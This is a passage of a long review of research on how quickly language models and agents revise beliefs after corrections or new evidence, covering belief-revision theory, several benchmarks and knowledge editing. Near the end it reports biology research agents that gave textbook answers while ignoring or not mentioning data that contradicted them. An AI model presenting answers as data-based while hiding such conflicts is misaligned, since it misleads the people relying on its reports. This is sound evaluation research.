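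| Extensionality | Treat logically equivalent statements alike | "Ana and Ben will come" and "Ben and Ana will come" have different effects |
| Closure | Believe whatever follows from the beliefs | It accepts that Monday meetings are online and that this one is on Monday, but denies that it is online |

The AGM rules describe a perfectly logical reasoner, and *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) warns that real situations may contain counterexamples to them. The success rule is the most disputed, because it requires accepting any new statement, however implausible. In the argument over Maduro's capture, it would have required accepting the first pasted article, even though the dispute was about whether to believe it. The AGM rules therefore suit constructed tests, in which the evaluator can declare the new statements true.

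The six rules also don't require a chatbot to keep its belief about Ana's role when the date changes. The Vacuity rule doesn't apply, because Monday contradicts Thursday. A chatbot that forgot everything except "the meeting is on Monday" after the correction would obey all six.

*AGM-Bench*, a set of 2,400 artificial reasoning problems, fills this gap with a rule called Preservation, which requires unrelated beliefs to stay the same. It also tests five of the six rules (all but Closure) and adds rules for repeated revision that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997. *A Consistency-Based Model for Belief Change* sets out four of the repeated-revision rules. Under the one that matters most for corrections, if a later statement contradicts an earlier one, the final beliefs should be the same as if the earlier statement had never arrived.

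This rule can require a model to discard too much. Suppose one message puts the meeting on Thursday in Room 4, and the next says it isn't on Thursday. The correction contradicts the first message as a whole, so a model following the rule would discard the room number too. An evaluator can avoid this by putting each fact in its own message.

The seven models tested on AGM-Bench included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from early 2025. All seven usually accepted the new statement and avoided contradictions, but they regularly violated the AGM postulates of Inclusion and Preservation. Over several revisions, they kept information that had been retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but deteriorated faster as revisions accumulated. A latency test that made one correction per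 conversation and probed only the corrected fact would have missed most of this.

The high rate of acceptance seems at odds with the DERELAB results of Sadhu and colleagues, in which models often kept an answer after a new fact had defeated it. The tasks probably differ in how much the model has to infer. Accepting that a meeting is on Monday takes no reasoning, while in DERELAB the model has to infer that a fact about Zibbers undermines a conclusion it drew several turns earlier.

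### Knowing when to hold

A test also needs new information that should not change the conclusion, as Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues showed in 2024. Their dataset, Belief-R, builds on a puzzle from psychology. People are told that if Lisa has an essay to write, she studies late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Most conclude that she studies late. Many drop that conclusion when they also hear "If the library is open, she studies late", because the library may be closed. They keep it when they instead hear "If she has a book to read, she studies late", which only adds another possible reason. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, and those that were good at dropping conclusions were often worse at keeping them.

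Those models are now old, and the right answers in Belief-R depend on how people ordinarily read the added sentence. In classical logic, an extra premise never cancels a conclusion, so Lisa would study late either way. *ReviseQA*, a 2025 benchmark by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, makes the changes explicit instead. Each turn adds or removes facts and rules, and the model has to work out the conclusion again. The models they tested often failed to stay logically consistent.

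### Which hypotheses survive

In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to state everything they still considered possible. Their benchmark, BeliefTrack, has two kinds of puzzle. In Rule Discovery, a hidden rule decides which triples of numbers fit. In Circuit Diagnosis, a circuit has one hidden fault. The model gets a list of candidate rules or faults, and after each turn it has to name every candidate the evidence hasn't ruled out. A program works out the correct set.

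For example, three of the benchmark's rules are that the numbers ascend, that their sum is over 10, and that the largest and smallest differ by at most 5.

| Turn | Evidence | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6 fits | All three |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 does not fit | Sum over 10 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7 fits | Sum over 10 |
| 4 | Correction to turn 2: 1, 2, 3 does fit | Ascending; difference at most 5 |

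Turn 3 adds nothing new, so a wrong answer there is a *failed stay*, while a wrong answer at turn 4, which changes the correct set of rules, is a *failed update*. Two rules eliminated at turn 2 come back at turn 4, so the model can't get the right answer by crossing rules off its previous list. It has to check every rule against the evidence again.

To test for the third kind of error, *failed isolation*, Xu and colleagues add a remark that contains no evidence, such as "I am certain that the correct hypothesis is" followed by a wrong hypothesis. The model fails if it answers correctly without the remark but wrongly with it. Outside a puzzle, a confident statement from a well-informed person would be evidence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that filters out too much may stop responding to legitimate feedback.

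Each test case runs three times and counts as a failure if any run is wrong, so the failure rates are higher than the chance of an error in a single run. For example, Qwen3.5-9B failed to update on 60% of the Rule Discovery cases, which would correspond to an error in about 26% of runs if the three runs were independent and all cases equally hard (1 − 0.74³ ≈ 0.6). The older Qwen2.5-7B failed on 97% to 99% of cases in every category. In a pilot with 135 Rule Discovery examples that contained irrelevant remarks, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 had error rates between 20% and 47%.

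Failures to update became more common as the correction came later. Xu and colleagues call the gap between the faulty evidence and its correction "correction delay", which differs from correction latency because it ends when the disconfirming evidence arrives. An error may become harder to correct the longer it stands, but a longer gap also usually means more text to search and more evidence to recheck, which could explain the result. A control with the same amount of text but an early correction would help separate the two explanations.

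BeliefTrack scores a failed update only at the turn of the correction, so it shows the share of cases with excess latency but not how long the delay lasts. An evaluator could measure the delay by continuing the conversation with redundant evidence and probing the model until it gives the right set.

### Training on the right set

Telling the models how to keep track helped little. A prompt with detailed instructions, including one to restore candidates after a correction, raised Qwen3.5-9B's failed updates in Rule Discovery from 60% to 69%.

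Reinforcement learning worked much better. In this kind of training, a model produces many answers and a score strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Xu and colleagues scored the overlap between the model's set and the right one:

reward = number of hypotheses in both sets ÷ number of hypotheses in either set

At turn 4 of the example, naming only "ascending" earns 1/2, and naming both "ascending" and "sum over 10" earns 1/3. Xu and colleagues trained separate copies of each model on the two puzzles, then tested every copy on both puzzles, using rules and faults it hadn't seen in training. The results for Qwen3.5-9B were as follows.

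| Failure rate | Before training | Trained on rules | Trained on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: failed stay | 47.0% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Rules: failed update | 60.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| Rules: failed isolation | 83.7% | 18.6% | 41.9% |
| Circuits: failed stay | 43.2% | 20.0% | 12.1% |
| Circuits: failed update | 62.7% | 21.4% | 15.9% |
| Circuits: failed isolation | 95.4% | 34.9% | 16.3% |

Training cut failure rates by 70.9% on average across both models and both puzzles. The average cut was about 87% on the puzzle a model had trained on and about 55% on the other puzzle. Training on rules cut the failure rate on circuits by 69%, while training on circuits cut the failure rate on rules by 42%.

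The training conversations contained no irrelevant remarks, yet failed isolation also became less common. Scores on a general mathematics test and a broad knowledge test hardly changed. These results are good evidence that small models can learn a habit of rechecking evidence and apply it to more than one puzzle. But both puzzles have a short list of hypotheses and evidence that either fits or doesn't, so the results only show transfer between similar tasks. Training on a measure also makes it easier to game.

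Xu and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors by asking the models to rank all the hypotheses. After a correction, a hypothesis that should have returned often stayed near the bottom of the ranking. Sometimes the untrained model ranked a surviving hypothesis first and then left it out of its answer. Xu and colleagues then calculated the average difference between the trained and untrained models' internal activity and added it to the untrained model's activity, which reduced failures by 46.1% on average. The Rule Discovery part of that figure is inflated because they chose the settings using the same examples they reported. On circuits, where they fixed the settings beforehand, failures fell by 13% to 24%.

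### Old values that come back

In BeliefTrack, the model has to work out the consequences of a correction. Models can also fail when the latest message states the right answer outright. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of updates to the same item, such as a user's preferred diet, and asked for the current value. They call answering with an earlier value "stale binding".

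In the simplest version, a variable changes several times among unrelated lines of text, and the model must give its latest value. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable had only one value. With two old values in a 20-line text, its accuracy was 91%, and with eight it was 51%. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable. Larger models stayed accurate with more old values. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one on 32 of 36 questions, even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right.

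To challenge newer models, Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations on a warehouse or a software build. Sixteen slots each hold one item. Each operation rotates the items among two, three or four slots, and it counts only if the log marks it as committed and in production. The model reads the whole log without tools and must name the item now in one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 queries correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. When the prompt instead listed the final contents of the slots, both models answered all 40 correctly.

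In nine of its misses, Opus reached its output limit without answering, so it was right on 18 of the 31 questions it finished. The 13 wrong answers all named an item that had been in the slot earlier. This is weak evidence of stale binding, because with 16 items and hundreds of moves, almost every item will have passed through every slot, and nearly any wrong answer would fit the pattern.

A published example looks more like a slip in a long calculation. Opus traced the item backward correctly through 210 moves and then misread one. A model that gets each move right 99.7% of the time would get through 210 moves without a mistake only about half the time. The logs show that the newest models can lose track of a state that has changed many times, which matters to anyone relying on an agent's memory of its own work. The logs provide little evidence about whether such a model would resist a correction.

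Guo and colleagues' purchasing and scheduling tasks are closer to ordinary use: users revise a budget or a deadline, and the model has to pick the best option under the current constraints. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each picked the best option on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts that included the full history. The remaining outputs were cut off, invalid or missing, and none was a readable choice based on an outdated constraint.

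### Why the old value wins

When a small model gives an old value, its internal activity usually still encodes the current one. Guo and colleagues trained a simple statistical readout to identify the current value from a model's internal activity just before it answers. On questions that the models got wrong by giving an old value, the readout assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. A readout trained on shuffled labels reached 3% to 6%. This doesn't prove that the models were using the information.

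The explanation Guo and colleagues propose involves attention, the process by which a language model draws on earlier text. The model gives each earlier position a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes information from the positions in proportion to their weights. In a simplified model that copies whichever value it attends to, suppose the current value scores d points higher than each of k old values. Then

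chance of giving the current value = 1 ÷ (1 + k × e^(−d))

With d = 2, the current value gets about 7.4 times the weight of any single old value. It is chosen 88% of the time when there is one old value, 48% when there are eight, and only 10% when there are 64. The percentage drops because each update adds another old value, even though the current value's score never falls. The usual way of encoding word positions also doesn't guarantee that the most recent statement scores highest.

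Real models have many layers, so Guo and colleagues tested the idea by measuring attention. After adjusting for length, they found that the share of attention on old values in Qwen2.5-7B was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model wrongly gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B the difference was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Attention on its own therefore explains Qwen's errors better than Llama's.

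In their tests on Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, they cut conversations short at different points and checked which value the model favored. In 39 of the 121 conversations that ended with an old value, the model already favored that value right after the update. In the other 82, it switched to the old value only as more text followed. An evaluator who probed straight after the update would therefore have recorded an immediate correction in two-thirds of these failures. This is a strong reason for latency measurements to require a lasting change and to put some unrelated conversation between the correction and the last probe.

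Mentioning the old value again can make a model more likely to answer with it, even if the message labels it as out of date. When Guo and colleagues moved such a message closer to the question without changing its wording, Qwen2.5-7B gave the old value 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either position. A user who tells a small model to "forget what I told you about visual learning" may therefore cause the mistake they want to prevent.

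### Redirecting attention

If attention to old values causes the errors, shifting attention to the current value should fix them. Guo and colleagues added a fixed amount, b, to the attention scores of the current value's positions and subtracted b from those of the old values, in selected parts of the model. This multiplies the weight of the current value relative to each old one by e^(2b). In the more successful version, they adjusted b for each question until attention reached a target ratio.

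That version corrected between 84% and 95% of old-value errors in five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and preserved at least 98% of the correct answers. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 5% to 81%. The method corrected only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B when it used one fixed b for all questions.

The attention repair works as a test of the cause, but it's an odd way to fix a chatbot, because a separate program must first find the current value and could then simply add it to the prompt. Guo and colleagues also tested this simpler method, inserting the value just before the question. The reminder worked better than the attention repair for Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral 7B, with accuracy above 98%. But Llama 3.1 8B reached only 65% with the reminder, compared with 89% with the attention repair.

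### What multiple choice hides

The answer format can hide many of a model's old-value errors. Guo and colleagues put 783 questions about changing preferences to Qwen2.5-7B twice, once with free answers and once with multiple choice. It was right on 69.3% of the free answers and 70.9% of the multiple-choice ones. Yet old values made up 82.1% of the free-answer failures and only 29.4% of the others. (GPT-4o labeled many of the free answers, so the first figure is somewhat uncertain.)

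When a model has to produce a value itself, it tends to retrieve one from the conversation, which still contains the old values. A list of options may replace some of those errors with other wrong answers without making the model any better at finding the current value. The old value made up about 25% of all free answers and 9% of all multiple-choice answers. Multiple choice will therefore make the same model look much quicker to correct if latency is measured until the model drops its old belief. The format will make little difference here if latency is measured until the model gives the right answer.

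### Traces of a corrected statement

A statement can still affect a model after it has been corrected, even when the model answers correctly. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, the October 2026 study in which later predictions still leaned toward Thursday after the meeting day was corrected, is mainly about sentences that mislead the reader. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer seems to be what the man hunted until "ran" shows otherwise.

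After reading such a sentence, 22 open models were more likely to misread an unrelated sentence in the same way. The effect was about three-quarters as large as that of a sentence in which the man really does hunt the deer. When 12 of the models continued fragments such as "While the nurse washed", the share of continuations that gave the verb an object also rose, by 5 percentage points on average.

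This happens because a model of this kind computes its internal state for "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and never revises it. The old state can still affect how the model processes later text. Replacing the states for "the deer" removed almost all of the effect in the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. With corrected facts such as the meeting day, however, the old value's influence in most models came from positions after the original statement, so that value had in some form spread to later text.

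Under the Darwiche–Pearl rule, any such trace is a fault. In real conversations a small trace may be sensible, because a meeting that has moved once may well move back. But this trace multiplied the odds of Thursday by up to 10, which is hard to justify after a plain correction.

### Dropping too much

A user can withdraw a reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false. AGM theory has a separate operation for this, contraction, which removes a belief without adding its opposite. In Park and colleagues' November 2026 experiment, a model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority and the highest score, 9 against 7 and 5. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score, but the models often dropped it.

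Park and colleagues found that the ten open models, when answering directly, showed the same weakness on average in two sets of logic problems, but not in stories that require keeping track of changing facts.

| Task | Right before the withdrawal | Right when the answer should stay | Right when it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
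| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |
| Stories (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |

A model that abandoned its answer whenever a user withdrew a reason would score very well in the last column of the first row without rechecking anything. Some of the written reasoning fits this pattern, because after a candidate lost priority, the model left it out and compared only the others. In a latency test, abandoning the answer this way would count as a fast correction in one half of the cases and a false correction in the other.

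This failure is the opposite of the one in DERELAB, where models kept defeated answers, even though both studies tested Qwen3-32B. The wording may explain the difference. A DERELAB conversation adds a fact, and the model has to work out that it matters. A model can easily take a message that begins "Withdraw" as a request for a different answer. If so, a model's latency will depend on how explicitly the user signals a change, and a test should include both kinds of message.

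An evaluator might also restore the withdrawn reason later, to see whether the model returns to its first answer. Under AGM theory's Recovery rule, restoring a withdrawn belief also restores everything lost with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later reports that she had a child. Recovery would bring back both the son and the daughter, though the novel was the only evidence for either. A checker that recalculates from the evidence still in force, as BeliefTrack's does, avoids this mistake.

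Asking the models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy on answers that should stay unchanged by only 3.2 percentage points on average across the four tasks. Fine-tuning on examples of withdrawal helped much more within each task, but what five models learned from choosing candidates transferred only slightly and unevenly to the other tasks. BeliefTrack's training transferred better, perhaps because its reward covered the whole set of surviving hypotheses, which is hard to get right without rechecking the evidence.

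## Testing agents on evidence they gather themselves

When a user corrects a chatbot, the evidence arrives in the next message. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task with tools, often has to discover its own mistake. Suppose an agent believes that a company keeps its invoices in a folder called Billing, and someone moves them to Finance without telling it. Its delay has four stages, in which it seeks the evidence by opening Billing, notices that the invoices are missing, revises its belief by concluding that they have moved, and acts on the revision by no longer looking there.

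### Timing the four stages

An agent's log lists its actions, its tool results and usually some written reasoning. An evaluator can number the steps and time each stage.

| Stage | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | The evidence becomes available | It first appears in a tool result |
| Noticing | It appears in a tool result | The agent's reasoning first mentions it |
| Revising | The reasoning mentions it | A probe shows a lasting change of belief |
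| Acting | The belief changes | The agent first acts on the new belief |

Say the invoices move at step 10. The agent opens Billing at step 18 and finds it empty, remarks on this at step 21 but blames a glitch, gives up the old belief at step 26 and searches elsewhere at step 30. The stages take 8, 3, 5 and 4 steps. Correction latency covers only the middle two stages, or 8 of the 20 steps. (A user who insists that the invoices are still in Billing may lengthen any of the stages.)

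Seeking and acting are easy to identify in a log. Noticing is harder to detect because an agent can take in a result without writing about it, but a probe kept out of the conversation history can help. Seeking also needs its own reference updater, because an agent that rechecked every folder at every step would have almost no seeking delay but would get little work done.

The log may also contain evidence that the model was not shown. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. On one level it made seven clicks in a single turn. The fourth click turned a bar orange and the fifth turned it grey again. The software recorded the board after every click but showed the model only the last one. The model first mentioned orange 32 actions and 67,000 tokens later, and it lost the level. Most of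 that delay counts as a delay in seeking evidence, because the model could have looked up the orange board at any time.

The researchers then restored the game and the conversation to a point in that level and let the model continue 40 times. It completed the level in 17 of 20 attempts with a message pointing to the missed board, and in 9 of 20 without one. A single log is weak evidence about an agent's latency, because the same agent in the same position recovers without help nearly half the time. At three points in other games, the message made no difference (14 of 30 attempts succeeded either way).

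### Card sorting

Psychologists have long used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to measure how quickly people react to hidden changes. The player matches each new card to one of four reference cards by color, shape or number of symbols, and is told only whether the match is correct, not which rule applies. After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without notice, and latency is the number of trials until the player follows the new one. The player gets feedback after every answer, so there is no seeking delay.

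If each reference card matches the new card in only one way, even a perfect player makes an average of 1.5 errors per rule change. The first answer after a change is wrong because the player is still using the old rule. That error eliminates the old rule and leaves two others, so the next guess is right half the time. Only errors beyond the 1.5 average count as excess latency.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared 120 people with five models. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than the people did, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many. Most errors by the four models that beat the people were perseverative, meaning that the models applied the old rule after it had changed. The people made more errors of other kinds. The researchers treat this difference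 as a sign of non-human learning, but near-perfect play would produce the same pattern, with one unavoidable perseverative error per rule change and, on average, half an error of another kind. The number of perseverative errors per change is a better measure of latency than their share of all errors.

Other models did much worse in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), which tested six open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, without step-by-step reasoning. The models got between 27% and 44% of 102 cards right, and picking one of the three rules at random for each card would give about 33%. People typically get 70% to 80% and need about two trials to find a new rule. The models did no better after many trials under the same rule than after a few, so there was no real correction whose speed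 could be measured. Lack of reasoning can't fully explain the failure, because GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage either and did well in the other study.

Ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, took the test in Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Their score converts latency into a number between 0 and 1:

score for one rule = 5 ÷ number of guesses needed to get five in a row right

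A rule that the player never completes scores zero. Eleven people averaged between 0.74 and 0.82, depending on the version. They had little room to improve, since the perfect player described above would average only about 0.79 with three possible rules and 0.73 with four. Even that player makes at least one error after each change. On the text versions, the best models matched or beat the people.

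Weaker models struggled when they saw pictures of the cards instead of descriptions. Most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they stopped following it or went back to one that the feedback had already eliminated. Measuring only the time to the first correct answer would have missed these errors.

### Reversals with noisy feedback

In reversal learning, one of two options pays off more often, until the two swap without warning. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) used options that paid 80% and 20% of the time and swapped them after trial 50. A loss on the option that had been better is four times as likely if a swap has happened as if it hasn't. If a player expects a 2% chance of a swap before each trial, Bayes' rule favors switching only after about three losses in a row. Switching after a single error is right in card sorting,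 but here it would usually be a false correction.

The researchers tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. Given a simulated player's record so far, Centaur predicted the player's next choice better than the original Llama did. When Centaur made the choices itself, some runs never switched after the swap and others seemed to choose at random throughout, while the original Llama switched more clearly.

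Centaur could predict well and still adapt badly because "the same as last time" is a good prediction on nearly every trial. That prediction fails mainly on the few trials after a swap. Correction latency depends on those trials, but they hardly affect an average score.

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) used a task in which the player learns whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words. At a hidden switch, all four answers reverse. A player who has grasped that the answers reverse together needs only one error to correct all four, while a player who relearns each word separately may need four errors.

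Zeng and Wang selected sessions in which the player did better than chance on the trial right after the first error. That trial used a different word. In those sessions, people got it right over 90% of the time and models about 80%, but these figures are high partly because the sessions were selected for success on that trial. The share of sessions that qualified is more informative, and it was lower for models than for people. For a set of open models, it was 16% and rose to 76% after training on sequences from the same kind of task.

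People also have a habit that may help them notice such changes sooner, although it makes them switch needlessly when nothing has changed. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that people become more likely to change their choice after any rare outcome, even one that supported the choice they had just made. None of the language models in the study did this. They followed whichever option had recently paid best.

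### Recovery after a change in the environment

Longer tasks give an agent more to relearn. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024; revised in 2025 to cover newer models) used a text version of Alchemy, a game in which players use potions to turn stones into more valuable ones. Hidden rules determine what each potion does. After ten trials, the researchers changed the rules without notice and let the game run for ten more.

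After the rules of the game changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned to their earlier scores when the prompt asked for a summary after each trial and included some general facts about the game. With the same help, GPT-4o learned the first set of rules well, but after the change it did no better than a simple strategy with no memory. Without the help, Gemini's and Claude's scores fell sharply after the change and did not recover.

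They removed the summaries and the facts together, so the experiment doesn't show that the summaries alone produced the recovery. That is plausible, though, because in games whose rules stayed the same, summaries without the extra facts were enough for three of four models to improve from trial to trial.

But notes can also preserve an outdated belief. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep their notes up to date. Its benchmark, ReScopeBench, contains 352 tasks in 18 simulated workplaces, such as a cinema booking system, and makes 26 unannounced changes along the way. For example, a delivery folder might move while the delivery policy stays the same. The agent should then correct the folder's location in its notes and keep the policy.

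The benchmark measures how many of the required updates are in the notes after the first affected task, and how soon the notes are completely right:

recovery timeliness = 100 × (L − τ + 1) ÷ L

L is the number of tasks until the next change or the end of the test, and τ is the first task after which the notes contain every update and still contain the valid facts the agent had already recorded. With L = 8, an agent whose notes are right after the first task scores 100, one that needs three tasks scores 75, and one whose notes are never right scores 0. The score is close to a correction latency, but it depends only on when the notes are first right, even if the agent later makes them wrong again. Because censored cases count as zero, the average combines slow agents with agents that never recover.

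| Model | Updates recorded after the first affected task | Recovery timeliness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.6% | 78.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.4% | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33.3% | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29.1% | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.7% | 3.0 |

Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score of the 20 models on both measures. GPT-6 Astra graded the notes, including its own. Even the best agents recorded under 40% of the updates after the first affected task, though many caught up later. In 487 cases where an agent's notes had been right before the change, agents had recorded 21% of the new facts after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. The agents kept about 90% of the facts that were still valid.

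Part of that delay isn't the agents' fault, because the first affected task may not reveal everything that has changed. To find the excess latency, an evaluator would have to measure the delay for each fact from the first tool result that contained evidence for it.

The logs also show agents reacting to a change without correcting their notes. The models averaged 10.7 rounds of tool use per task before a change and 12.7 on the first task it affected. GPT-5.5 also used more rounds, but it tried to edit its notes slightly less often than before. An agent that finds the new folder and finishes the job, but leaves the old folder in its notes, may have to find the new one again next time, much as small models return to old values in a long conversation. A test that ended after the first task would record this as a fast correction.

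### Observations that leave the belief unchanged

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) examined agents' beliefs just before and after an observation in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. In a typical failure, an agent sees a knife on the counter and then goes off to look for a knife. The researchers collected 100 such failures from agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning.

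They probed each agent with a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact and compared the raw scores it gave to the two answers:

belief = (score for "yes" − score for "no") with the history − (score for "yes" − score for "no") without it

The subtraction removes any general leaning towards "yes" or "no". Before the agent acted, its belief was close to neutral. After it chose an action but before it saw the result, it held a strong, wrong belief. The result then moved the belief slightly in the right direction, but it was still wrong. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. An evaluator who probed only before the action and after the result would have missed that the wrong belief formed in between, when the agent had no new information from the game.

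When the researchers added a description of the true situation to the history, the agents' beliefs became correct and they completed more tasks. This suggests that their incorrect beliefs had held them back, although the description repeated the missed fact in plain words, which may have made it easier to notice.

One remedy was to have agents write down what they expected an action to do, compare that with the result, and then update a written summary of the situation. The benefit depended heavily on the agent. On a set of simulated science tasks, the score of a Qwen2.5-3B model trained by imitation rose from 20% to 49%. DeepSeek V3.2 already reasoned before each action, and its score on familiar ALFWorld tasks rose only from 55.7% to 56.4%.

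In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a note stating the fact the agent had missed improved its next move, while advice to check, which is easier to give, did not. In one game, the next move matched that of a successful attempt 7 or 8 times out of 16 with no help, 3 times after the advice and 15 times after the note.

However, improving the agent's next move didn't lead to better results over whole games. Over 975 games in each condition, combining such notes with other aids raised the average score from 18.8 to 19.2, well within the margin of error. Training the model to check its rules more often made it complete fewer levels in the same time. Checking shortens the seeking stage, but it uses time and tokens that the agent also needs for playing.

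### AI scientists that ignore their results

Research agents should be good at all four stages, because testing hypotheses is their job. In their April 2026 study of over 25,000 runs by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, Ríos-García and colleagues examined the reasoning in a sample of the logs (traces). Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and marked the connections between them. On 25 traces that people also labelled, Claude's labels matched theirs 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the people's labels matched one another.

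| What the trace contained | Share of traces | Stage it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis the agent never tested | 53% | Seeking |
| Evidence the agent gathered and ignored | 68% | Noticing or revising |
| No update to any belief | 71% | Revising |
| A belief revised after a test refuted it | 26% | Revising |

Neither figure measures how often agents fail to revise a wrong belief. The 71% may include agents that had nothing to revise because their first hypothesis was correct. The 68% counts every trace in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, and a long trace gives an agent many chances to do so. A latency measure would use only the runs in which the agent held a wrong hypothesis and received evidence against it.

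Another experiment in the study comes closer to that. The researchers started agents partway through an earlier run, with its tool calls and results already in the history. In routine workflows, agents that inherited the first steps of a failed run succeeded about as often as agents that started fresh. In tasks that required testing hypotheses, such as identifying an unknown compound, inheriting a successful run helped only when agents inherited nearly all of it. An evaluator could use the same method to start several agents from the same mistake and measure how long each takes to correct it.

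Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer agents on 18 questions from an existing benchmark about gene activity in individual cells. They edited the data files so that they either lacked the evidence for the correct answer or pointed to a different answer, then ran each agent separately on every version. The agents used models including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol.

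The Claude agents scored 95% with the original data and 83% with no data at all, so they already knew most of the answers. When the evidence was missing, they still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. In 35% of these runs they reported that the data could not settle the question, but in most of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. One agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was not in the dataset, then answered PECAM1 as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting. The format makes this more likely because the agents had to pick one of the listed answers. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" cut the credit for the original answer by more than half.

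Reversed evidence is a harder test because the data support a different listed answer. The Claude agents followed the data in 61% of these runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Across all the tests, only 41% of their runs gave the right answer on the original data, reacted to missing evidence and followed reversed evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every original question correctly but met all three conditions only 31% of the time.

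Each version had its own run, so the results show how often an agent keeps an old belief despite contrary evidence, but not how long it takes to abandon one. An evaluator could measure that time by reversing the data midway through a run, after the agent has stated an answer, and timing from the reversal.

A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology. An agent that is 95% sure of an answer (odds of 19 to 1) should keep it unless the data favor another answer by more than 19 to 1. Zhang and Li reply that in most runs where the agent kept its original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. The agents were also only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types (67%).

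Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, so that the agents could not use what they knew about the genes. The agents then followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, which shows they could analyze the data. It doesn't show that they had been wrong to resist the reversed evidence before, since Bayes' rule also gives data more influence when there is no prior knowledge to outweigh. The agents' failure to mention the conflict is harder to defend, because someone reading the answer would assume that it came from the data and would have no reason to check whether the data or the textbook was wrong.

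## Testing corrections to a model's stored knowledge

The biology agents that kept the textbook answer against their own data probably drew it from knowledge stored in their weights. Sometimes that knowledge is wrong or out of date, and a developer wants to correct it for every conversation, without users having to paste in an article. Knowledge editing, also called model editing, is meant to do this without retraining the whole model. It changes the model's weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. Researchers usually write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as *Space Needle, city, Seattle*, and the edit replaces the object.

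### How one editing method works

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that many later studies test. ROME is based on an experiment to find where a model stores a fact. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states. They ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which usually stopped it from answering "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its recorded value. If the model answered "Seattle" again, that state was important for recalling the fact.

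Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, in a middle layer at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that recovery came from the layer's feed-forward module, the part that processes each word position separately.

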